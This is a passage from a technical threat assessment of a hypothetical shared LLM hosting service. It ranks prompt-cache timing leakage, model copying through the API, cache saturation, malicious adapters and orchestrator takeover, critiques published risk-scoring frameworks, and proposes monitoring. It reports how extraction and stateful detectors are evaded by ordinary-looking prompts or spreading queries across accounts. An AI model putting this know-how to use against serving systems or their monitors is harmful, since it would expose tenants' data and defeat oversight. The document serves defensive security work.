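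Workflow monitoring tools are another target, because they keep copies of what passes through the connectors. One such tool, LangSmith, records each step an AI agent takes. Miggo Security found that a crafted link could send a signed-in LangSmith user's access token to an attacker, who could then read the recorded steps. The Hacker News notes that these records can include database queries, customer records and source code. If the law firm used a tool with a similar flaw, a lawyer who clicked a malicious link could expose text from confidential documents, even if the document store itself was secure.

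### Demonstrations and real attacks

The numbers in brackets below are CVSS scores, which rate the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10.

| Case | Affected versions | Remedy | Evidence of attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, network messages | Servers with either optional feature on and reachable (9.8) | None available in March 2026; restrict access to the ports | None reported | The Hacker News |
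| SGLang, crash-replay tool | The replay tool (7.8) | None available in March 2026; open only trusted files | None reported | The Hacker News |
| LMCache | 0.3.9 to 0.5.5, as a separate server open to the network (9.8) | None available on October 7, 2026; keep the port local or on a trusted network | None reported | The Hacker News |
| Ollama | Before 0.17.1 (9.1) | Update; add a login | None reported | The Hacker News |
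| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Up to 1.17.7; before 1.17.5, only in one operating mode (9.0) | Update to 1.17.8 | Demonstrated by researchers | Wiz |
| Ray, open job interface | Clusters without a login that strangers can reach | Turn on tokens, available from 2.52.0; restrict network access | Attacks since 2023 | Lumelsky and Elbaz |
| Ray, attack through a browser | Before 2.52.0 (9.4) | Update | Listed by CISA | Saglam |
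| GPUStack, administrator access | Before 2.2.0 (9.8) | Update, preferably to 2.3.0 | Listed by CISA | KIberblick |
| AgentCore | Sandbox mode (7.5) | Switch to VPC mode; filter DNS | Demonstrated by researchers | The Hacker News |
| LiteLLM | Before 1.83.7 | Update; replace stored keys | Listed by CISA | Help Net Security |
| LangSmith | Before 0.12.71 (8.5) | Update | None reported | The Hacker News |

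CISA lists a vulnerability only if it has evidence that attackers have used it. In September 2026 it added flaws in LiteLLM, Starlette and the workflow orchestrator Kestra, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

Every case in the table with confirmed attacks involves software that ran commands from unauthorized people. The cases involving malicious files and container escapes are demonstrations or reports without known attacks. This is a reason to close management interfaces first, but the difference may partly be that some attacks are easier to notice. Mining software uses a lot of computing power, while a malicious file could copy prompts for months without slowing anything down. Some of the evidence is also old. According to MITRE's record for the NVIDIA flaw, CISA knew of no exploitation on July 18, 2025, but that was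 only a day after Wiz published its findings.

A high severity score doesn't mean that a particular deployment is vulnerable. JFrog, which disclosed the LMCache flaw, scored it 9.8 for servers that other machines can reach. If the cache runs inside a single vLLM process, the vulnerable port doesn't exist.

### What tenants share on Knative

Knative is an extension of Kubernetes for running serverless programs. Its developers have published a threat model that lists the components users share. Each team of users has a *namespace*, a section of the cluster with its own programs and permissions.

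| Component | What it does | Shared? |
|---|---|---|
| Ingress gateway | Directs incoming requests | Usually |
| Activator | Handles requests when no copy of the program is available | Yes |
| Autoscaler | Counts requests and sets the number of copies | Yes |
| Controllers | Create and configure programs in users' namespaces | Yes |
| Webhooks | Check configurations and can change them | Yes |
| Event brokers | Store messages and pass them on | In most versions |
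| Queue proxy | Measures load and limits requests for one copy | No |

Some controllers must be able to create programs in any namespace, so an attacker who takes one over could move from one team's namespace to another's. An attacker who can run code in the shared system namespaces could probably carry out most of the other attacks too.

Knative's threat model aims to protect teams from each other, including from deliberate attacks, but it assumes that all the teams belong to one organization. A provider with unrelated customers, such as a hospital and a law firm, therefore can't use the document as evidence that Knative would keep them apart.

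Knative also relies on Kubernetes for several protections. The cluster's administrators have to prevent programs from escaping their containers, set permissions correctly and restrict traffic between namespaces. Restricting traffic is difficult because some shared components distinguish users by the host name in a web request, which ordinary Kubernetes network rules don't examine. The developers recommend adding software such as a service mesh, which can check who is sending each request. They also exclude attacks that affect Knative and everything else in the cluster equally.

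If the hypothetical provider used Knative, each replica would count as one copy of one program. That program would process both the hospital's and the developers' requests, and namespaces have no effect inside it. Even perfectly configured namespaces would therefore not stop a malicious adapter that the engine had already loaded.

### Checking privileges and reach

The platform team finishes this part of the assessment by asking what an attacker could do after taking over each component. This depends on the component's *privileges* (what its service identity allows) and its *reach* (what it can connect to).

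The team should test what each component can access, using a test copy of the service. From inside each component, the team lists every available credential, tries to use each one for actions the component doesn't need, and tries to connect to every other component and to the internet, including by DNS. Reading the configuration isn't enough, because a proxy or a copied example can change who has access, as happened with GPUStack and LMCache.

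| Component | What it needs to do | What should fail in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Check keys and send requests to replicas | Changing adapters; giving orders to the container orchestrator; running commands for an ordinary tenant |
| Replica | Read the base model and the checked adapters | Writing to the adapter store; managing other replicas; opening connections to the internet |
| Adapter checker | Read one upload and write one clean copy | Any network connection; reading another tenant's files |
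| Autoscaler | Read load measurements and set the number of replicas between four and twelve | Starting a different image; reading secrets; exceeding twelve |
| Container orchestrator | Start and stop all the provider's programs | Any command from a tenant, a replica or the internet; any login that doesn't identify a person or program |
| Engineer's laptop | Log in to the orchestrator for a limited time | Using yesterday's login; running commands sent by a web page |
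| Law firm's workflow orchestrator | Call the firm's adapter and search one client's documents | Opening another client's files; sending text to an unapproved address |

The law firm has to run the last test itself, since the provider has no rights over the firm's software. For its own systems, the provider adds a sixth entry to the register: takeover of the container orchestrator. The preconditions are an interface that the attacker can reach and either a missing login, a stolen credential or an unpatched flaw. The platform team owns this entry.

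Suppose the test shows that replicas can write to the adapter store because the upload service and the engine share one identity. A developer whose malicious file took over one replica could then replace the hospital's adapter, and the altered version would remain even after the provider restarted every replica. The provider could prevent this with almost no effort by giving the service and the engine separate identities and limiting the engine to read-only access. The attacker could still read prompts on any replica that loaded the malicious file, so the provider should also suspend adapter uploads until the checker is ready.

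## Ranking the threats by architecture and use

The provider's register now holds six threats, and its teams can't deal with all of them at once. To put them in order, the provider gives each threat three numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

risk = feasibility × success rate × impact

Feasibility is how fully the attacker meets the conditions the attack requires. The success rate is how often the attack works once those conditions hold. Impact is the harm the attack causes, scaled so that the worst outcome for this provider is 1.

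The provider multiplies the numbers, so a threat with a zero for any of them scores zero overall. If the provider added them, an attack on patient records that nobody could carry out would still score points for its severity.

Each fact should affect only one of the three numbers, because lowering two of them for the same reason understates the threat. A developer who wants to time the hospital's cached prompts has to reach the same replica, and that condition belongs under feasibility. A busy server also blurs the timings, and that effect belongs under the success rate.

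### The ranking with everything shared

All the numbers here are invented, but they stand for the kind of judgement a real team would make.

| Threat | Feasibility | Success rate | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing leakage through the cache | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.324 |
| Copying through the API | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.224 |
| Scheduler saturation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Compromise through an uploaded adapter | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

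Cache leakage ranks first. Anyone can open an account and the cache is unsalted, but the attacker also has to know the hospital's instructions, so feasibility is 0.6. The success rate is moderate because the timings are harder to distinguish at noon than at night. Impact is 0.9 rather than 1.0 because the attack confirms a guess about only one patient at a time.

Copying is the easiest of the four because it is cheap and quick, and a copy would probably do well at one narrow task. The provider would lose business, but no patient or client would be harmed, so the impact is only 0.4.

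In theory, three accounts are enough to saturate the service, but the attacker can't see how the router spreads the prompts over six replicas. The attack also slowed some models far more than others in published tests. If it succeeded, all users would have to wait, but the service would recover and no data would leak.

The adapter threat has the highest impact because a malicious file could expose everything on a replica. Its feasibility is 0.2, assuming the provider accepts only safetensors files, so an attacker has to find a flaw in the loader. If the provider also accepted pickle files, feasibility might be 0.9, which would raise the score to 0.45 and move the threat from last place to first.

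The other two entries, interference between requests and takeover of the container orchestrator, have no scores yet. The engine team hasn't run its tests of overlapping requests, and the platform team hasn't finished checking what each component can reach. The provider should list these two above the ranking so that nobody mistakes them for the least important threats.

### The ranking after separating the tenants

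Suppose the provider now gives each tenant its own cache salt and moves the hospital to its own replicas, whose only adapter is the hospital's.

| Threat | Score before | Changed input | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying through the API | 0.224 | None | 0.224 |
| Scheduler saturation | 0.18 | Impact falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Compromise through an uploaded adapter | 0.10 | Impact falls from 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.08 |
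| Timing leakage through the cache | 0.324 | Feasibility falls from 0.6 to 0 | 0 |

Copying keeps its score because a developer uses the same API and gets the same answers as before, but it now ranks first.

The impact of saturation halves because the hospital no longer waits behind developers, though the law firm and the developers still do. Feasibility stays at 0.5 only if the provider buys extra replicas for the hospital. If the provider instead gives the hospital two of the existing six, two accounts could fill the remaining four, and feasibility should rise.

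A malicious adapter can no longer read the hospital's prompts, but it can still read the law firm's contracts, so its impact falls only to 0.8. This assumes that replicas can't write to the adapter store. If an attacker could still replace the hospital's adapter there, the impact would return to 1.0, and the adapter threat would rank above saturation with a score of 0.10.

The zero score for cache leakage covers only the hospital's prompts, which the provider's entry names as the asset. The reseller's customers still share a salt with each other. If the provider registered leakage among them as a separate threat, with the original feasibility and success rate and an impact of 0.3, it would score 0.108 and rank second.

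### How firm the order is

Few people could justify choosing a feasibility of 0.5 over 0.6, so a score such as 0.324 is less precise than it looks. The next table shows what happens to the first ranking if every input could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction.

| Threat | Lowest score | Original score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache leakage | 0.200 | 0.324 | 0.490 |
| Copying | 0.126 | 0.224 | 0.360 |
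| Saturation | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.294 |
| Uploaded adapter | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.180 |

Cache leakage always ranks above the uploaded adapter, but any other pair of threats could change places. The provider should therefore treat the ranking as two rough groups, or measure the inputs that most affect it.

The provider can measure success rates with the tests described earlier, for example by timing its own cache with two test accounts. It can partly measure feasibility by trying to open twenty accounts. Impact remains a judgement, and the provider shouldn't make it alone, because the 0.4 for copying reflects a loss to the provider, while the 0.9 for cache leakage reflects a loss mostly to patients. The formula can't determine how much revenue is worth one patient's privacy, so someone has to decide, preferably with the hospital involved.

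Multiplying likelihood by impact can also give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance. A threat with a likelihood of 0.1 and an impact of 1.0 scores 0.1, as does one with a likelihood of 1.0 and an impact of 0.1. A provider that could survive the nuisance but not the disaster may want an extra rule, such as reviewing every threat with an impact of 1.0 regardless of its score.

### FRAME: a questionnaire and a database

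Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, present a framework that automates most of this scoring. It's meant for people who know their own system but aren't specialists in attacks on models. It works in five steps:

1. Someone answers 33 questions with one particular attacker in mind. Eleven ask how bad certain outcomes would be, 18 ask about conditions that help or hinder an attack, and four describe the model and its data. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system.
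2. For each attack on its list, FRAME multiplies the answers about the relevant conditions to get feasibility.
3. It estimates the success rate from a database of published attacks.
4. It combines the outcomes that the attack could cause into an impact score.
5. It calculates a risk score from 0 to 10 and ranks the attacks. ChatGPT then writes a scenario for each of the top five.

The main formulas are

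*F* = product of the scores for all relevant conditions

*N* = (log(*F* + ε) − min) / (max − min)

*L* = *N* × success rate

risk = 10 × *L* × impact, up to a maximum of 10

where ε is a small number that prevents the logarithm of zero, and min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(*F* + ε) among all the attacks on the list. FRAME calculates *L* separately for digital attacks and physical ones, such as a sticker that fools a camera, and combines them as

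1 − (1 − *L*digital)(1 − *L*physical)

A service that receives only text has no physical route, so only the digital figure applies. Apart from using a scale of 0 to 10, FRAME then differs from the provider's formula mainly in the second line, which rescales feasibility.

To estimate a success rate, FRAME first looks for published attacks that match both the attack and the system. If there are none, it accepts less similar ones and gives them less weight. Suppose close matches succeeded 80% of the time and have a weight of 3, while distant ones succeeded 40% of the time and have a weight of 1. The estimate would be (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4) / 4 = 0.7. (These weights are invented.)

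FRAME gives impossible attacks a score of zero. If a system shows users only its decisions, for example, every attack that needs probabilities scores zero. This is sensible, since multiplying several middling answers could otherwise give an impossible attack a respectable score.

### How an impossible attack reorders the list

Rescaling always gives the least feasible attack on the list *N* = 0, and therefore a risk of zero, even if that attack is quite feasible. In the provider's first ranking, this would happen to the uploaded adapter, the threat with the highest impact.

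Adding a fifth attack that nobody could carry out makes the problem worse. Its feasibility is 0, so it becomes the new minimum and raises *N* for cache leakage, saturation and the uploaded adapter by different amounts. Copying is the most feasible attack, so its *N* stays at 1. Shapira and colleagues don't give a value for ε, so the table shows results for two values, with the success rates and impacts unchanged.

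| Threat | Simple product | Rescaled, four attacks, ε = 0.001 | Impossible attack added, ε = 0.001 | Impossible attack added, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache leakage | 0.324 | 0.428 | 0.517 | 0.478 |
| Copying | 0.224 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| Saturation | 0.180 | 0.238 | 0.335 | 0.294 |
| Uploaded adapter | 0.100 | 0 | 0.397 | 0.250 |

The impossible attack changes the ranking even though nothing about the provider has changed. With ε = 0.001, it moves the uploaded adapter from last place to second and copying from second place to last. With ε = 0.1, saturation overtakes copying and the adapter stays last.

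With four attacks, the adapter's feasibility of 0.2 is the minimum, so its *N* is 0. Adding the impossible attack, with ε = 0.001, lowers the minimum to log 0.001. The adapter's *N* is then (log 0.201 − log 0.001) / (log 0.801 − log 0.001), or about 0.79. A feasibility of 0.2 now counts almost as much as one of 0.8, so the ranking depends mostly on success rate and impact.

If an impossible attack has already set the minimum, ruling it out afterwards doesn't help. This may happen often, because many of the more than 70 attacks on FRAME's list need access that an ordinary customer lacks.

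An attack that depends on eight conditions, each scored at 0.7, has a feasibility of only about 0.06, while one that depends on two has 0.49. Without some adjustment, such as the logarithm, an assessor could make a threat look smaller just by describing its conditions in more detail. FRAME could keep the logarithm but use fixed limits, which would stop one attack from affecting another's score.

Fixed limits would also allow comparisons between attackers. FRAME's questionnaire covers one attacker at a time, and the most feasible attack on each list gets *N* = 1. If the provider completed the questionnaire once for a developer and again for a thief with the hospital's key, it couldn't safely merge the two lists. The same applies to a system with several models, although Shapira and colleagues suggest ranking each model's risks separately and then combining them.

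### Two more errors to correct

FRAME's formula for impact, as printed, is

impact = product of (1 − severity) over all the outcomes that the attack causes

According to the accompanying text, impact rises with the number and severity of the outcomes, but under the printed formula it falls. An outcome with a severity of 0.9 gives an impact of 0.1, and one with a severity of 1.0 gives zero. The provider's scores would then be 0.336 for copying, 0.12 for saturation, 0.036 for cache leakage and 0 for the uploaded adapter, so the two threats that could expose patients' notes would rank last.

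The intended formula is probably

impact = 1 − product of (1 − severity)

An attack with two outcomes of severity 0.6 and 0.5 would then have an impact of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The published results fit this version better. In one test case, the owners worried most about wrong outputs, and the attacks that cause wrong outputs got the highest scores. The mistake may therefore be only in the printed formula, but anyone who builds a spreadsheet from it will get a misleading list.

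The other error affects threats that a defence has already weakened. FRAME multiplies the old risk score by the attack's success rate under the defence. Since the old score already includes the original success rate, this counts success twice. The correct update multiplies the old score by the new success rate divided by the original one. If a defence cuts the success rate of cache leakage from 0.6 to 0.3, the score should fall from 0.324 to 0.162, which would put the threat third. FRAME's update gives 0.324 × 0.3 = 0.097, which would put it last.

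### What the database and the validation can support

FRAME's success rates were measured mostly on other kinds of system. Its database draws on papers published since 2010 in leading journals and conferences, about 56% of them on computer vision. Attacks on availability, which slow a system down or stop it from working properly, make up only 4% of the records. In language processing, 94% of the records are attacks that cause wrong outputs, and most of the rest concern privacy.

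This is little evidence for scoring saturation. FRAME would have to borrow a success rate from less similar systems, perhaps image models, whose requests don't compete for a KV cache. Of the 25 availability attacks on its list, 21 corrupt the training data. The other four use inputs that increase the model's computation, but FRAME defines their harm as a slowdown "without affecting other users", which excludes the harm that makes saturation a threat to the provider.

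The questionnaire has no questions about other tenants, shared caches or orchestrators. The closest question is how easily an attacker can observe things like response time. An assessor who used FRAME alone would produce a ranking that left out cache leakage.

The database also contains extraction errors. ChatGPT extracted the details of each attack from the papers, and a manual check of 50 random records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Researchers tend to publish attacks that worked, so an average of published success rates is probably too high for an unstudied system.

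Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems:

- a model that scores product reviews
- an email filter that detects malware
- a traffic controller for mobile networks
- an image quality ranker
- a controller for satellite beams
- a classifier of product relevance

People who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed with the top five threats. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning also discussed each system and rated the results. On average, they gave the rankings 9 out of 10 for accuracy, and the individual scores 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

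For the review model, the attacker posed as a buyer. The top threats were repeatedly rewriting a review until it ranked well (5.984) and practising on a substitute model first (5.593). Two ways of slowing the system scored 2.849 and 2.737, and copying the model scored 2.682. The owners agreed that manipulated reviews were the main danger, because they expected users or administrators to notice a slowdown quickly.

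These ratings show that the results seemed reasonable to knowledgeable people, which is useful for a tool aimed at non-specialists, but not that the rankings were correct. The specialists saw FRAME's output before they rated it, and the owners judged a list built from their own answers. A stronger test would have asked the specialists to rank the threats before seeing FRAME's list. Detailed ratings of the top five are also weak evidence about whether a threat further down deserved a higher place. The specialists did notice that FRAME's questions leave out how many queries an attack needs, which matters because monitoring could make an attack with many queries harder to carry out.

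### Weights from experts

In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) collected judgements more carefully. They asked eight experts to compare two items at a time on a nine-level scale. In one comparison, the experts judged whether it is harder for an attacker to get data similar to the training data or control over what a sensor detects.

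Comparing items in pairs tends to be more accurate than rating a long list, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten items make 45 pairs, while two groups of five need only 20 comparisons within the groups and one between them. Bitton and colleagues arranged the properties of attacks in such groups and asked experts to revise answers that contradicted each other. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.6 counts as strong.

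The experts gave the most weight to the access and knowledge an attack requires, and less to its impact and success rate. As a result, the techniques ranked most severe need little more than the ability to query a model. They include copying the model and searching for inputs it gets wrong. Corrupting the training data ranked low despite its possible impact, because the attacker needs write access to that data.

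Most providers would therefore probably rank copying above cache leakage if they adopted these weights. The hypothetical provider ranks copying second because its most valuable models are the customers' adapters, which developers can't call. The experts also considered denial of service less severe than tampering or disclosure, though a hospital that needs answers during an emergency might disagree. A provider can reasonably start from the experts' agreement on general severity, but it still needs to assess who uses its service and for what.

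### Attack graphs

The provider's formula scores each threat separately, although attackers can combine them. An *attack graph* shows how one step makes another possible. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source program that builds such graphs from facts about a network and rules about attacks. A rule might be that an attacker who can write to the training data can corrupt the model if the provider regularly retrains it.

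Each route has a likelihood. If an attacker needs several steps, the program multiplies their likelihoods. If any one of several routes is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one works. For two independent routes with likelihoods *p* and *q*, that is

*p* + *q* − *pq*

Multiplying the result by the impact gives the risk. Bitton and colleagues calculated it for two ways of making a model misclassify an input:

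| Route | Steps and their likelihoods | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model until an altered input works | Find the input: about 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Break into the web server, then a database, and corrupt the training data | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.1 |

The second route causes twice the harm but has half the risk, because every step has to succeed. An assessor who scored only the last step would have ranked it first, with a risk of 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.23.

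These likelihoods are judgements too. The figures for breaking into the server and the database come from an older version of CVSS, which rates how complex an attack is and doesn't measure how often it succeeds. The printed rule for attacks on models also contains an error. It gives the best-performing attacks the lowest likelihood, while the example does the reverse. Following the printed rule would raise the last step of the second route from 0.35 to 0.71 and the route's risk to about 0.2, making the two routes practically equal.

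The provider could use a graph for the goal "a developer learns something from a patient's notes". With everything shared, its register offers two routes:

- Cache timing has a likelihood of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
- A malicious adapter has a likelihood of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The chance that at least one attack works is 0.36 + 0.10 − 0.036 = 0.424. Separating the caches would reduce it to 0.10, while stopping adapter uploads would reduce it only to 0.36. This comparison is more useful for choosing what to fix than the two separate scores, because it shows how much danger to the hospital would remain after each fix.

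The result assumes that the routes are independent, but both start with an account that anyone can open. If the two attacks tend to succeed or fail together, the true figure lies between 0.36 and 0.424. The graph also omits any route that nobody has entered, such as a stolen hospital key or control of the container orchestrator, either of which would lead to the same notes.

MulVAL can find routes through a large network efficiently, but people have to write the rules. Bitton and colleagues list fifteen components of a machine-learning system, such as the training data, the model store and the program that serves the model, but none is a cache or batch that several customers share. The provider would have to write the rules for shared caches and batches itself and revise them whenever it changed the engine.

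### What exposure, defences and records add

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that an assessor should score a whole application and not just its model. They describe an application by its model, the way it builds prompts, its data, its tools, its authority to act, and the people who oversee it. They then make risk depend on five things:

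- **Exposure:** how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system
- **Feasibility:** the knowledge, access and money an attacker needs, and whether the attack can be repeated
- **Impact:** the harm, including legal and reputational harm
- **Defence maturity:** whether the controls have been tested and still work when attackers adapt
- **Observability:** whether the organization could work out afterwards what happened

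They don't give a formula for combining the five, so the result is a checklist, not a score. Multiplying the five would also count some facts twice. For example, a cache salt that makes timing leakage infeasible would count once for that and again as a mature defence, although it removes the threat only once.

Observability is the most useful addition to the provider's three numbers. Saturation immediately shows up in waiting times, but a developer who times the cache sends ordinary requests, so the provider might never know that the attack happened or which patients it affected. If two threats have similar scores, the provider has good reason to deal first with the one it couldn't detect. Good records don't prevent the first leak, though, so they shouldn't reduce a threat's feasibility.

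Natanzi and Tang also assign priorities to seven common applications. A public chatbot without tools gets "medium" and a model fine-tuned for a specialized field gets "medium-high". The other five, which include document-search assistants, coding assistants and email agents, all get "high". These ratings are judgements, and they don't help much in choosing between two applications rated "high". The reasoning behind them is more helpful, because it explains that risk is greatest where an application combines untrusted text, private data and the power to act. An instruction hidden in a document might rarely fool an email agent, yet do more damage than an attack that always makes a simple chatbot say something offensive.

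### How architecture and use change the ranks

No study has measured how the order of these threats changes between types of deployment, so the directions in the next table are judgements based on which preconditions a deployment adds or removes. Each direction is relative to the provider's original shared service. The last column gives the nearest measurement or report.

| Deployment or condition | Copying | Cache leakage | Saturation and cost | Uploaded adapter | Nearest evidence |
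|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated to one customer | Lower | None between customers | Lower | Lower | None; strangers lose their access |
| Shared by several customers | Starting point | Starting point | Starting point | Starting point | Measured on test servers for cache leakage and saturation |
| Serverless | Same | Lower if replicas often shut down | Higher, especially cost | Same | Measured cost attack on an ordinary web server |
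| Resold | Higher | Higher among the reseller's customers | Higher | Same | Measured leakage through gateways; reported copying through proxy services |
| Tool-using | Same | Higher if many agents start with the same public text | Higher | Same, but attacks through tools join the list | Measured average of 39.5 model calls per task |
| Heavy load | Same | Lower while the load lasts | Higher | Same | Measured on test servers for both changes |
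| More sensitive data | Lower in relation to the others | Higher | Same | Higher | None; this is a judgement about harm |
| Open registration | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Reported campaigns with thousands of accounts |

Administrators, suppliers and anyone who steals a key can still attack a dedicated deployment, even though it keeps strangers out. Takeover of the container orchestrator, which the provider hasn't scored yet, could easily become the top threat there. Low scores for the four threats in the table would then be a poor measure of the deployment's total risk.

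On a serverless platform, a replica loses its cache when it shuts down, so an attacker has less time to check it for another user's text. Shutdowns also make each new burst of traffic more expensive, because the platform has to restart replicas. For rarely used models, cost may become the main threat.

Reselling makes copying and saturation harder to deal with because the provider can't easily tell apart the people who share the reseller's account.

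Giving a model tools changes which threats belong on the list, as well as their order. The law firm's workflow orchestrator reads documents from opposing parties and can search the firm's files. Natanzi and Tang say that access to tools and authority to act often predict risk better than model size does. They offer no measurements to support this, but a model can send a client's file to a stranger only if it can send data outside the firm. The law firm should therefore put attacks that use the orchestrator's tools at the top of its own register, even though the provider's register doesn't include them.

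The ranking can change with the data even if the system stays the same. If the hospital left, the base model would handle only the developers' prompts. With an impact of 0.3 instead of 0.9, cache leakage would score 0.108. Saturation would fall to 0.09 and the uploaded adapter to 0.08, as in the second ranking, and copying would lead with 0.224. FRAME's test cases show a similar difference. For the email filter, reconstructing private emails from the training data scored 6.222, while the highest-scoring privacy threat to the review model scored 2.682. The email company faced privacy rules that made any leak more serious. These scores only illustrate the effect, because they still depend on what the owners said about impact.

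Closing registration would make all four attacks harder. If it halved the feasibility of each, every score would halve and their order would stay the same. But threats that don't need an account, such as an exposed management port, would move up relative to these four. A provider that starts checking its customers' identities should therefore reassess the threats it had ranked lower.

Load affects cache leakage and saturation in opposite ways, and an attacker can choose the hour, so the provider should score each threat at the hour when it is most likely to succeed, not at an average hour. Suppose cache timing succeeds 80% of the time at night and 20% at noon, while saturation succeeds 40% of the time at night and 80% at noon. The night figure gives cache leakage a score of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432. The noon figure gives saturation a score of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24, which ranks it above copying.

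## Monitoring for the threats that rank highest

The preconditions in the register show what to monitor, because meeting one usually leaves a trace. For example, a developer has to send guesses to time the cache and collect thousands of answers to copy the model. The hypothetical provider starts by monitoring its three highest-scoring threats and takeover of the container orchestrator, which has no score yet but could expose every tenant.

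| Threat | Signal | Where to measure it | Innocent activity that looks similar | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache leakage | Many prompts with the same long beginning and small changes after it, often asking for very short answers | Gateway, plus the engine's count of cached tokens | A developer testing versions of a prompt; a form with one changing field | Engine team |
| Copying | Accounts that share a card, a network or a prompt template; prompts that work through a subject systematically | Gateway and billing records | A university class; a company comparing models | Gateway team |
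| Saturation | A nearly full cache, evictions and long waits, with a few accounts holding most of the memory | The engine on each replica | Long contracts before a deadline; a program stuck in a retry loop | Platform team |
| Orchestrator takeover | A program using a right it has never used; a new administrator key; an unfamiliar outgoing connection, including DNS | The orchestrator's audit log and each machine's network records | An engine upgrade; an engineer repairing a fault at night | Platform team |

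The team that receives an alert needs the authority to act on it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes one team that detects misuse, investigates it, bans the accounts and passes its findings to the people who improve the safeguards. The hypothetical provider is too small for such a team, so each threat's owner investigates and the gateway team suspends accounts. The gateway team should phone the hospital before suspending its key.

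Pattern-based signals miss the developer who already has a copy of a referral letter and needs only one request to check it. But that request has to begin with the hospital's 1,600 tokens of instructions, which no other tenant has a legitimate reason to send unless they come from a public template. If the engine team changed vLLM to record which tenant first filled each block, a single match on the hospital's blocks by another tenant could trigger an alert. Once every tenant has its own salt, such a match would mean that the salts aren't working.

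Cache saturation is easy to miss in averages. If a replica's cache is normally half full and an attack fills it for two minutes, the five-minute average is only 70%. The GPU's memory reading doesn't show saturation either, because vLLM reserves its cache memory when it starts, whether or not requests are using it. The platform team should read cache use from vLLM every few seconds.

### Signals that appear only in combined records

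**Accounts.** In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026, the average account sent too few requests to stand out. Attackers can also spread an evasion attack across accounts to get past a detector that keeps a separate history for each one. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested a detector that bans accounts for sending similar images. Six attacks each got past it with fewer than 25 accounts, and the quickest needed two on average.

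One way to find coordinated accounts is to start with total traffic. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026), which isn't about model APIs, proposes scoring each time interval and then, with those scores fixed, checking which accounts keep taking part in suspicious intervals. Suppose ten hours look suspicious. An account that is normally active one hour in five should appear in about two of them, so one that appears in nine deserves a closer look. This method doesn't help with accounts that the attacker uses once and abandons.

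If the router spreads 60 cache guesses evenly over six replicas, each replica receives only ten, but adding up the replicas' records reveals the probing. To detect saturation, the platform team also needs a figure for each replica, because one full cache and five at 40% average 50%, which hides the full one.

Comparing records from different layers of the system can reveal attacks that a single record would miss. In the slowdown that Zhao and colleagues produced, requests waited while the GPU sat idle and the server reported no errors. Demand could explain either the long waits or the idle GPU, but not both at once, so the combination points to a fault. Ray's dashboard showed idle GPUs while criminals were mining cryptocurrency on them, so comparing it with the hardware's own readings could have exposed the miners. To combine such records, the provider needs synchronized clocks and a request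 identifier that both the gateway and the engine store.

### How well detectors of copying work

Individual copying requests look ordinary, so Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare whole windows of traffic with past traffic that the operator believes to be innocent. An encoder turns each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector then calculates

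difference = *S*(new, new) + *S*(past, past) − 2 × *S*(new, past)

where *S* is the average similarity between prompts from the two groups. If new traffic resembles past traffic, the three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. If the averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the difference is 0.3. The operator sets the alarm level by comparing innocent windows with each other, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

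Liu, Guo and Dong tested it on 14 pairs of hostile and innocent prompt collections, with 1,500 prompts per window:

| Hostile share of the window | Windows that the detector flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Suppose the hypothetical provider's developers send 60,000 honest prompts a day. Someone who collects 100,000 answers in ten days adds 10,000 prompts a day, or one in seven, which this detector would probably notice. Spread over 100 days, the same collection would make up only 1.6% of the traffic, less than the smallest share in the test. Small windows don't solve this. On five of the pairs, when 5% of the prompts were hostile, the detector caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 prompts but only 1.2% of windows of 100.

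The hostile and innocent prompts also came from different sources, such as Wikipedia text and film reviews, so the detector may partly have been recognizing a change of subject. If so, it could also flag an honest customer who starts a new project.

Detection depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In a later benchmark, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who include two of the detector's designers, tested the same method on two kinds of copying. The detector flagged all 20 batches of prompts built from templates and follow-up questions, but none of the 20 batches from a general pool in which 80% of the prompts came from real chats. Each batch held only 50 prompts, but all were hostile, and the earlier study had caught nearly all fully hostile windows even with 100 prompts. The prompts' ordinary content is therefore a likelier reason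 for the failure than the small batch size.

Ordinary prompts didn't necessarily produce a worse copy. In a separate comparison with other models, the copy trained on the general pool averaged 61.1% on six tasks, and the one trained on templated prompts averaged 59.1%. The benchmark's false-alarm rate of zero is also weak evidence, because it is based on four innocent batches. A detector that wrongly flags a fifth of innocent batches would still have a 41% chance of flagging none of the four.

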